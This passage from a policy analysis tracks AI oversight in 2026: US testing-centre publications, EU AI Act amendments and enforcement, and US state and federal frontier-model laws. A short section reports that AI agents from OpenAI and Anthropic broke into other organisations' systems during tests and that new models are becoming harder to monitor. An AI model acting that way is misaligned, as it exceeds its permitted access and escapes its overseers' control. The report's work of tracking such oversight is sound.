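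The October benchmark is harder to classify. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. The government chose the subject, but Scale published the benchmark and its results for about 30 models. This is evidence that the centre still works with outside partners, but not that it can publish its own findings. NIST's wider output can also be mistaken for the centre's. The plans reported in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, for example, belong to the whole standards institute.

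The centre's web page is an unreliable guide to what it has published. A copy from 24 November lists July's GLM-5.2 assessment under "News and Updates", but not the later Kimi K3 assessment or the October advice. Someone who checked only that page would think the silence began on 17 July, when NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared.

The Wall Street Journal story is stronger evidence of a halt than the gap itself. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, it reported that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June.

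But the centre published two assessments the following month. The instruction may have exempted these because both were of Chinese models, or officials may have relaxed it. The gap since then is also shorter than an earlier one, when the centre published no evaluations for more than nine months between December 2024 and September 2025.

### What members of Congress asked

A Republican senator had raised the matter before August, the month the Associated Press gave for Congress's questions. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported a larger role for the National Security Agency (NSA) in testing and wanted the two bodies to work together. He argued that if the research were published, other researchers could build on the findings and businesses could learn which Chinese models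 to avoid.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked more broadly about the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) reported that they also asked how the government assesses frontier models, and that the questions came a week after the deadline for setting up a voluntary review process.

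Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the most specific questions. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) asked why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements and why officials had blocked its assessments. He also complained that its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer reported on propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test for them in future. He wanted answers by 1 September.

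The published GLM-5.2 assessment supports his complaint, since it has sections on general ability, cyberattacks, hijacking and safeguards but none on censorship. The administration had told the centre in its own AI Action Plan to research this subject and publish the results "as appropriate". That phrase allows the centre to withhold them, so it is hard to call the omission a broken promise. The omission still reduces what the centre publishes, and an observer could easily miss this because the number of evaluations of Chinese models had gone up.

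### The British record in 2026

The UK institute kept publishing evaluations of models from both countries in 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covered an American model that had alarmed security officials. According to a summary on a security blog, the model's performance kept improving as the institute gave it more computing power. But the simulated networks it attacked had no active defenders, so it might fail against a well-protected system.

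The institute has thus published a worrying result about a product of its partner Anthropic at least once, which is some evidence against the fear that close ties would keep it from publishing such results. A published result can't show how the institute treats the ones it doesn't publish.

In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the two bodies asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

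The British institute doesn't publish everything either. DSIT's figure of more than 30 models tested by July 2026 is far higher than the number of separate evaluations in the table. DSIT's figure can't be compared directly with the US centre's 40, because the centre counted evaluations and may have tested the same model several times.

Results can also appear long after the testing. When AISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July 2026, it cited internal testing from 2025. An observer who counted only publications at the end of 2025 would have missed that testing. It makes sense to record both the test date and the publication date for each evaluation, and to revise the count when older results come out.

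### When testing leaves no public trace

The Wall Street Journal's sources said in June that the centre was still evaluating models internally. The government was also building a separate system. Executive Order 14409, as Budd describes it, directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. Only people with security clearance can see classified results, and the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

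According to the Wall Street Journal story, some administration officials thought the order gave a new group the work that the centre was already doing. The centre's page at NIST gives it the lead only on "unclassified evaluations", although the agreements of May 2026 also support classified tests. The centre could take part in the classified tests alongside the NSA, or it could lose most of its cyber testing to the NSA, in which case the function would have moved.

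Such a move would not automatically cover the centre's other subjects. According to Budd's summary, the classified process deals with cyber abilities. If the centre had stopped testing whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons, even a very active cyber programme at the NSA wouldn't replace that testing.

The government could often publish a headline result, or at least the number of models tested, without revealing methods or details. The serious reasons for secrecy mostly apply to those. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and publishing test questions lets developers train their models on them, which makes later scores meaningless. Scale AI held back its chemistry data to prevent this kind of training.

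A similar dispute over a Pentagon office shows that outsiders can learn from staffing and budgets even when reports are withdrawn. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that the office responsible for independent weapons tests had taken its public reports offline. A defence official said this was because adversaries might use AI to find American weaknesses in them. Outsiders still knew that the office had lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget after an earlier order, which was evidence of a retreat. There is no sign of a comparable cut at the US AI centre, whose annual appropriation has stayed at $10 million.

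Several other kinds of evidence can help, but each supports a different claim.

- Developers' system cards are the documents that companies publish with a new model to describe its abilities and tests. If a card names the US centre as a tester, that is good evidence that a test took place. A missing mention proves little, because the company decides what to include.
- Job notices show what a body plans to do. Under the centre's earlier name, NIST advertised for someone to evaluate American and foreign systems and brief government officials on the findings. The notice is weak evidence of current work, since nobody may have filled the post.
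- Testimony to Congress can provide numbers that a press office won't give, and a false answer can have legal consequences. The most useful questions ask how many models the centre has tested since June, for how long and on which subjects.
- Inspectors general and congressional auditors can examine classified work and sometimes publish a summary of it. Their findings would probably be the best evidence available, but they tend to arrive a year or more after the events.

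Given this evidence, the US centre was probably still testing models in the summer of 2026. The evidence for the autumn is weaker. In October, CNA wrote that the centre had a role in testing frontier systems before deployment, but did not give the number of tests or name any recent model.

If the government publishes no new evaluations, outsiders can't tell from that whether testing has stopped or continues in secret. Some of the government's defenders may argue that it continues, and critics may take the silence as proof that it has ended, but neither group can see the work. An official's general assurance that testing goes on doesn't settle the question either.

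An observer should record publication and testing separately. Publication of evaluations devoted to American models has fallen since 2024, whatever is happening in classified settings. The observer should list the amount of testing since the summer as "unknown", with the date of the last evidence. If Lutnick gave Congress the number of models tested in each quarter since 2024, the observer could replace that entry without learning any classified results.

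## Checking what the law requires

An observer can read exactly what a law requires because it is public, whereas the terms of a testing agreement may be secret. But a single amending law can delay some duties, soften others and create new ones, so a one-word summary such as "rollback" or "simplification" leaves out most of what it does.

### A coding sheet for legal changes

An observer can avoid this by treating each duty separately and answering the same five questions about it, before and after the change.

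| Question | What to record | Sign of weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | The companies, products or authorities that have the duty, with any size threshold | Fewer of them have it |
| What must they do? | The action and the standard, such as "ensure" or "support" | A lower standard, or no action |
| From when? | The date, and any exemption for products already on sale | A later date or a wider exemption |
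| With what sanction? | The largest penalty, and who can impose it | A smaller penalty, or nobody able to impose it |
| Can the change be reversed? | Who would have to act, and whether the change lapses by itself | A weakening that lasts until someone repeals it |

Asking how a change can be reversed distinguishes between changes that look equally large on the day they happen. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, while repealing a statute takes a legislature. A postponed duty takes effect on its new date unless legislators act again, but restoring a weakened duty requires them to act.

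The entries should come from the official text, because even good summaries contain errors. For example, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date the EU adopted its latest amendments. But Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June.

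### The new dates in the EU's AI Act

Those amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, are a good test of the sheet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. Its main duties fall on providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, which use one in their work.

The strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. Others are part of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

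The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on stand-alone systems were due to start.

| Duty | Old start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
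| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| National "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Ban on AI-made intimate imagery and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New |

Providers of stand-alone systems originally had 24 months from the Act's entry into force to prepare. They now have 40 months, two thirds more. For AI in products, the period has grown by a third, from 36 months to 48.

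The Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the ones behind chatbots, are the part closest to frontier AI safety. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* points out that these rules kept their timetable, including the extra duties for the largest models. According to Euronews (2025), the trade association CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, wanted the EU to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as a "systemic risk". That would have freed some models from the extra duties, but the final text doesn't raise the threshold. The Omnibus therefore contains very little retreat on frontier models.

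### Systems that escape for good

The new dates also give more systems a lasting exemption, which the table doesn't show. High-risk systems already on the market at the cut-off date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The 2024 Act set this cut-off at 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved it to the dates when the duties now start, 16 months later for stand-alone systems and 24 months later for AI in products.

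Suppose a company first sells a hiring program in November 2027. The old timetable would have required the program to meet the high-risk requirements from its first day on sale. Under the new one, the company can still sell the same version in 2030 without ever having met them. European Union legislators explained in the preamble that one unit lawfully sold before the cut-off exempts later units of the same type and model.

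Only a significant change in design ends the exemption, and regulators and courts have yet to settle what counts as significant. Companies update their software often, so the exemption may still end quickly in practice. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On the coding sheet, the postponement therefore counts as temporary for the rules but possibly permanent for some products.

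### Duties that became softer

The clearest softening is in the rule on staff training. From 2 February 2025, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", the knowledge needed to use AI systems sensibly. They now have to "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level. An authority can still ask whether a company took any measures, but it has less basis for asking whether the staff learned enough.

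The Commission wanted to remove the companies' literacy duty altogether, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but Parliament and the Council kept this weaker version. The duty had already applied for almost 18 months, so it is an exception to the claim in an online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

Legislators also shortened an entry in a public register. A provider whose system is used in a high-risk field can avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, but it must then register the system. The Commission proposed deleting this requirement. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, compared the deletion to letting food companies leave out the list of ingredients. Legislators kept the requirement, but providers no longer have to include a summary of their reasons.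 Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists and researchers now have less information about how providers reached their conclusions.

Mid-sized companies have much the same duties as before, but their maximum fine is now lower. The Act's general maximum for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but have fewer than 750 employees, the maximum is now whichever is lower. For such a company with a worldwide turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3 million.

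The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift would normally fall outside the definition, while software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would fall inside it. This change is harder to code because the legislators added that any system whose failure would endanger health or safety still counts, so the narrowing may be small.

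The other change is that machinery now falls largely outside the Act's own high-risk rules. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This duty is marked "moved" on the sheet, but it would become a loss if the Commission missed the date or wrote weaker requirements.

### Duties and powers that grew

The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not consented. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system meant to produce such content, or by selling one without adequate safeguards if anyone could foreseeably and repeatedly get such content out of it. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such content. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, the highest under the Act.

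AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* accepted that these harms are severe, but argued that a "headline ban" should not distract from the delays and loopholes in the same deal. The coding sheet supports treating the ban separately from those delays and loopholes. A ban on fake nude images doesn't help someone whom a faulty hiring program rejects in 2027, so the new duty can't make up for the postponed one.

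The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also gained powers. It alone now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers will have little effect unless the office has enough staff to use them.

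### The case for the delay

When the Commission published the proposal, Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) quoted the defence that "simplification is not deregulation". The best argument for this view is that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate and robust, for example, but leaves standards to describe how a company can show this. If a company follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised), authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

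The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. The European Parliament gives the second deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026. The later date is more plausible, because the Commission did not renew its request until the second quarter of 2025 and the same slides projected the first standards for late 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described exceptional measures to speed up the work, such as skipping the final vote on a draft that had done well in consultation.

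By then it was too late for August 2026, when the duties were due to start. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation. Many national authorities were late as well. Had the duties started on time, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, which would have cost small companies proportionately more than large ones with legal departments. The Omnibus also leaves the main requirements for high-risk systems largely intact, which suggests that legislators were not trying to get rid of them.

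### The case against it

A coalition of civil society organisations coordinated by the network EDRi reached the opposite conclusion. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) called the law "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply" and argued that it encourages industry lobbying and undermines the EU's credibility. Companies had known the requirements since 2024. The AI Act lets them comply without harmonised standards, which only make compliance easier to prove, and it lets the Commission issue "common specifications" if the standards don't arrive. On this view, the missing standards were a reason for the Commission to issue those specifications.

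The delay may also encourage companies to wait. A provider that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little over a competitor that did nothing, and both may now expect another postponement. Liberties points out that people remain exposed for longer to errors and discrimination by systems without adequate safeguards.

The critics disagree about how bad the result is. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, conceded in its statement *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) that the negotiations had "blocked the most harmful proposed changes". But the final text delays the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, even if the standards arrive early. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explained, that was the maximum delay in the Commission's proposal, which would have started the duties once standards and similar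 tools were available.

Much of this dispute is about whether the delay was justified, which the coding sheet doesn't measure. The postponement is a retreat from the dates in the 2024 Act, even if every reason for it was good. It counts as continuity if the baseline is instead what companies had to do in July 2026, because the high-risk duties had not begun. The literacy duty became weaker on either baseline.

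### What would settle it

The two sides make different predictions about December 2027. If the delay was only to allow time for the standards, the duties should start once the standards exist. If the real obstacle was opposition to the duties, legislators will probably find a reason to postpone them again.

| | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | Legislators postpone them again |
|---|---|---|
| Standards ready in time | The delay did what its supporters said it would | The critics were probably right, since the stated obstacle has gone |
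| Standards still missing | The EU can apply the duties without standards, so the first delay looks less necessary | Both explanations remain possible |

A standard should count as "ready" only once it gives companies a legal presumption of compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens after the standards bodies publish the standard and the Commission reviews it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard published in October 2026 is therefore not ready yet. Companies also need time to apply the standards, so an observer might decide now that "in time" means listed by 2 June 2027, six months before the duties start.

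If the standards are late and legislators postpone again, the best remaining evidence would be whether the Commission had used its fallback of publishing common specifications. Doing so would give it a much better claim to have tried.

Observers would get some warning of a second postponement, because the first took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another by late March 2027 for it to take effect before 2 December. The EU can move faster in an emergency, so if the Commission has proposed nothing by April, a second delay is less likely but still possible.

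### What ended when Trump revoked the 2023 order

The Omnibus took eight months and involved two legislative bodies. In the United States, President Trump removed the main federal duty on frontier developers in a day, when he revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025.

Most of that order gave instructions to federal agencies, but one part placed a legal duty on companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the Commerce Department how it was training the model, how it protected the model from theft, and how the model did in safety tests. Operators of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order did not require companies to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model.

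The reporting duty and a proposed rule that would have made the reports quarterly both ended with the order. The US testing centre and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived because they didn't depend on the duty. The immediate loss of information was probably small, since few if any models released by then had used enough computing power to pass the reporting threshold. The loss would have grown as later models passed it.

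### How far the states filled the gap

California and New York have since passed laws aimed at the same developers.

| | Biden's order | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Companies training models above 10²⁶ calculations | Developers above the same threshold, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| What must they do? | Report training, security and test results to the federal government | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Register, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
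| From when? | Early 2024 to 20 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| With what sanction? | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can reverse it? | The president alone | The state legislature or Congress | The state legislature or Congress |

The state laws go further than Biden's order. They require developers to publish their safety plans, while the reports under the order were confidential. They also cover incidents after release and are harder to undo.

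But no state law restores the reports the federal government used to receive. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find when using their own models internally. These summaries are the closest substitute for the old reports, but the office doesn't test frontier models. Neither duty was in force for the more than eleven months between the revocation and the start of California's law.

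Illinois has done less to fill this gap. The Illinois laws listed in National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (May 2026) cover biometric data and the use of AI in employment. They may protect people from discrimination, but they don't require a frontier developer to tell any government what it is training. A later Illinois law on frontier models would need its own column in the table.

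Colorado shows that states can retreat too. Its AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by high-risk systems. On 14 May 2026 the governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people that a system is in use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

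### Federal pre-emption up to December 2026

The state laws now contain most of the binding duties on American frontier developers, so an observer has to check whether federal law has pre-empted (displaced) them. The Trump administration has tried to pre-empt them in several ways.

- On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
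- On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt burdensome state laws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), states would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, but "should not be permitted to regulate AI development".
- On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

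Broadband Breakfast points out that none of these is a statute. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The administration was also slow to carry out its own order. According to the National Law Review, the Justice Department had set up the task force by May, but the Commerce Department had not finished its list of onerous laws.

Congress could pre-empt state laws, but had not done so by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that the Senate once rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1. The most serious attempt since then is a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI, while leaving them free to regulate its use.

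In exchange, the draft would have created federal duties stricter than California's. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed independent auditors check their compliance every six months. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million per violation per day. The audits, the transparency rules and the main limits on state powers would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

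A law like this would need two entries on the coding sheet, one for the new federal duties and one for the states' loss of power to add their own. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to that loss, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers of CCIA replied that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most and may drive some services out of certain states (both reported in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

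The pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, which would override state rules only where they are weaker than the federal ones. The difference matters a great deal for the verdict because a floor could only add to the protection in force, while a bar on new duties might leave a state unable to respond when a new danger appears.

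*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new majorities, which take over in January 2027, make a federal floor more likely. For now, the California and New York laws stand, and the correct entry for pre-emption is "attempted".

### Britain's missing bill

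Britain has no law on frontier AI for a government to weaken, so a retreat can only be measured against earlier promises. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. By December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill.

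The law has not changed since 2024, and Labour has not kept its manifesto promise. However, it set no date and could still legislate before the next general election, due by August 2029. Until then, an observer can check each King's Speech for a bill and look for a published draft.

### An accord with audits and no legal duty

The White House accord of September 2026, with its outside auditors, board committees and dated steps, uses much of the language a British bill might have contained. In the first two rows of the coding sheet (who has to act and what they have to do), it looks stricter than Biden's order, in which he only asked companies for information.

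The row for sanctions is empty. A company that dismissed its auditor in February would break its commitment, but no official could fine it for breaching the accord. Any lawsuit for misleading customers or investors would rest on laws that existed before the accord. Each of the six companies can also leave the accord without asking a legislature or a court.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft also relied on outside auditors, but it would have given them legal backing. They would have needed a licence and had full access to a company's records, staff and systems, and a company that refused would have risked a penalty of $1 million a day. No law gives the accord's auditors that backing. If Congress passed the draft's audit rules, the companies' press releases might hardly change, but a regulator could then punish a company that broke its promise.

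## Checking whether the rules are enforced

If nobody imposes the fines a law provides for, companies can break it as freely as they can break the White House accord. The law's text stays the same, so an observer who checked only the coding sheet would see no change.

A company that cares only about money will compare the cost of obeying a rule with the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined. Suppose a duty costs €1 million a year to obey and the fine for ignoring it is €15 million. If the regulator catches one offender in five each year, ignoring the duty costs €3 million a year on average, so obeying is cheaper. If the regulator then loses most of its investigators and catches one in 50, the average falls to €300,000 and ignoring the duty becomes cheaper. Real companies also worry about their reputation, and many obey the law anyway, so their behaviour would change less than this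 example suggests.

### What to count

Regulators usually work up to a fine in stages, and an observer can count the cases that reach each one.

| Step | What the regulator does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Asks a company for documents or answers | Recipients, subject, and whether they have to reply |
| Evaluation | Tests the company's model, or has experts test it | The model and the access the testers got |
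| Formal investigation | Opens a case on a suspected breach | The company and the rule |
| Order | Requires a change, or takes the product off the market | The change and its deadline |
| Fine | Imposes a penalty | The amount, and what is left after appeals |

The time between steps matters as much as the totals, because a regulator that opens ten investigations a year and finishes none will look active for a while. The observer should also note when the regulator learned of each suspected breach, since the later dates won't show a long delay before the first letter.

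Some cases end early for good reasons. A company may fix the problem after one letter. Under the EU's AI Act, it can also offer commitments, which the European Commission can make binding before closing the case (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A binding commitment belongs in the "order" row, even though no fine follows.

### How long the first fine usually takes

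The best-known comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. Within days, campaigners complained about Google to the French data protection authority, which fined the company €50 million on 21 January 2019. The next month, the board that coordinates the national authorities reported that 11 countries had imposed about €56 million in fines. The fine on Google made up nearly 90% of that total.

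Ireland, which supervises most of the large American technology companies because their European headquarters are there, was far slower. It had opened 15 inquiries into technology multinationals by the end of 2018 but didn't fine one until December 2020, when Twitter had to pay €450,000. Larger fines came later, including €225 million for WhatsApp in September 2021 and €1.2 billion for Meta in May 2023.

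The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is a closer match in one respect, because the Commission itself enforces it against the largest platforms, as it does the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Christoph points out that dividing GDPR enforcement among 27 countries slowed it. The Commission sent X, formerly Twitter, its first information request under the DSA after seven weeks and opened a formal investigation in under four months, but it did not issue the €120 million fine until December 2025.

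The last column applies each timetable to the AI Act, counting from 2 August 2026.

| Case | Investigation opened | Fine | Same pace under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: France and Google | Within days | After 8 months | March 2027 |
| DSA: the Commission and X | After almost 4 months | After 27 months | November 2028 |
| GDPR: Ireland and WhatsApp | After 6 months | After 39 months | November 2029 |

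Three cases are too few to establish an average, and all three ended in a fine, so they leave out investigations that ended without one. But they do show that a first big fine within a year would be fast.

### The AI Office's requests since August

The EU's AI Office could only hold informal talks with developers until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August, while the law firm article on Mondaq dates them to 29 August.

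The office almost certainly sent the requests on 24 August, the earlier of the two dates. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The 29th is probably the date of her LinkedIn post about the requests, since it was a Saturday and Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that she posted that weekend.

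Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. A second set of questions, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Mondaq describes these companies as developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or joined the informal talks.

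The Commission didn't name any recipients at first. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office had not written to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some. A company's absence from the list of recipients would therefore be weak evidence that the office was ignoring it.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine. Christoph gives the maximum fine as 1% of worldwide turnover, while Mondaq gives it as 3%. Mondaq is right, because Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3% limit for ignored requests as for other breaches by these developers.

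In October, news reports named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the information requests. AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, linked the requests to those incidents and reported that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, which matches the August letters. The October reports therefore probably gave new details about the first round of requests rather than describing a second.

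On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

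Virkkunen said that every company had answered the August requests and that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But she also told Portuguese media, including ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026), that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, a company that is willing to comply can still fail to report an incident.

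| Step under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Record on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information requests | Two rounds, on 24 August and 6 November |
| Evaluations | None announced |
| Formal investigations | None announced |
| Orders | None announced |
| Fines | None announced |

Headlines can make enforcement look further along than it is. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office was "investigating" the two companies. Three weeks later, Virkkunen still described formal investigations only as a possibility.

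The Commission also uses other laws against AI harms, so a count of AI Act cases alone would miss some of its enforcement. In January 2026 it opened a Digital Services Act (DSA) investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission also sent questions about "nudification" apps to Meta, Google's search engine and app store, and Apple's app store on 2 December, the day the AI Act's ban on such tools took effect. It sent those questions under the DSA too, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

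### How many people enforce the Act

Figures for the AI Office's staff range from 34 to more than 150, mainly because they count different things. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement. Other figures come from AP, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS).

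| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | The whole AI Office, in six teams | Commission official, in Soares |
| 38 | The AI safety team | The same official |
| 34 | The regulation and compliance team | The same official |
| 36 | The unit that evaluates frontier models | Stan |
| About 35 | People working on enforcement | Touzet, in Soares |
| 38 | Additional posts | The Commission's proposal, reported by AP |
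| More than 150 | People probably needed | Dagens PS |

The smaller figures overlap, so adding them up would count some staff twice. Stan's 36 and the official's 38 probably describe the same team. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Virkkunen put that team at over 40 in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. Touzet's figure could refer to that team or to the compliance team. If both teams count as enforcement, the total is 72, about half the office.

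The 38 additional posts are separate from the 38 people already in the safety team. AP reported in July that the EU was "now expanding" the office by 38 people, but Soares describes the same posts as a proposal that depends on the EU's 2027 budget, so they don't belong in a count of current staff.

These posts are also mainly for other work. In its proposal for the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission estimated that the office would need 53 full-time posts for its new tasks, supervising AI systems and running a sandbox for them. Existing staff would fill 15, so the office needed 38 more. If the EU doesn't fund those 38, the new tasks could take people away from supervising frontier models.

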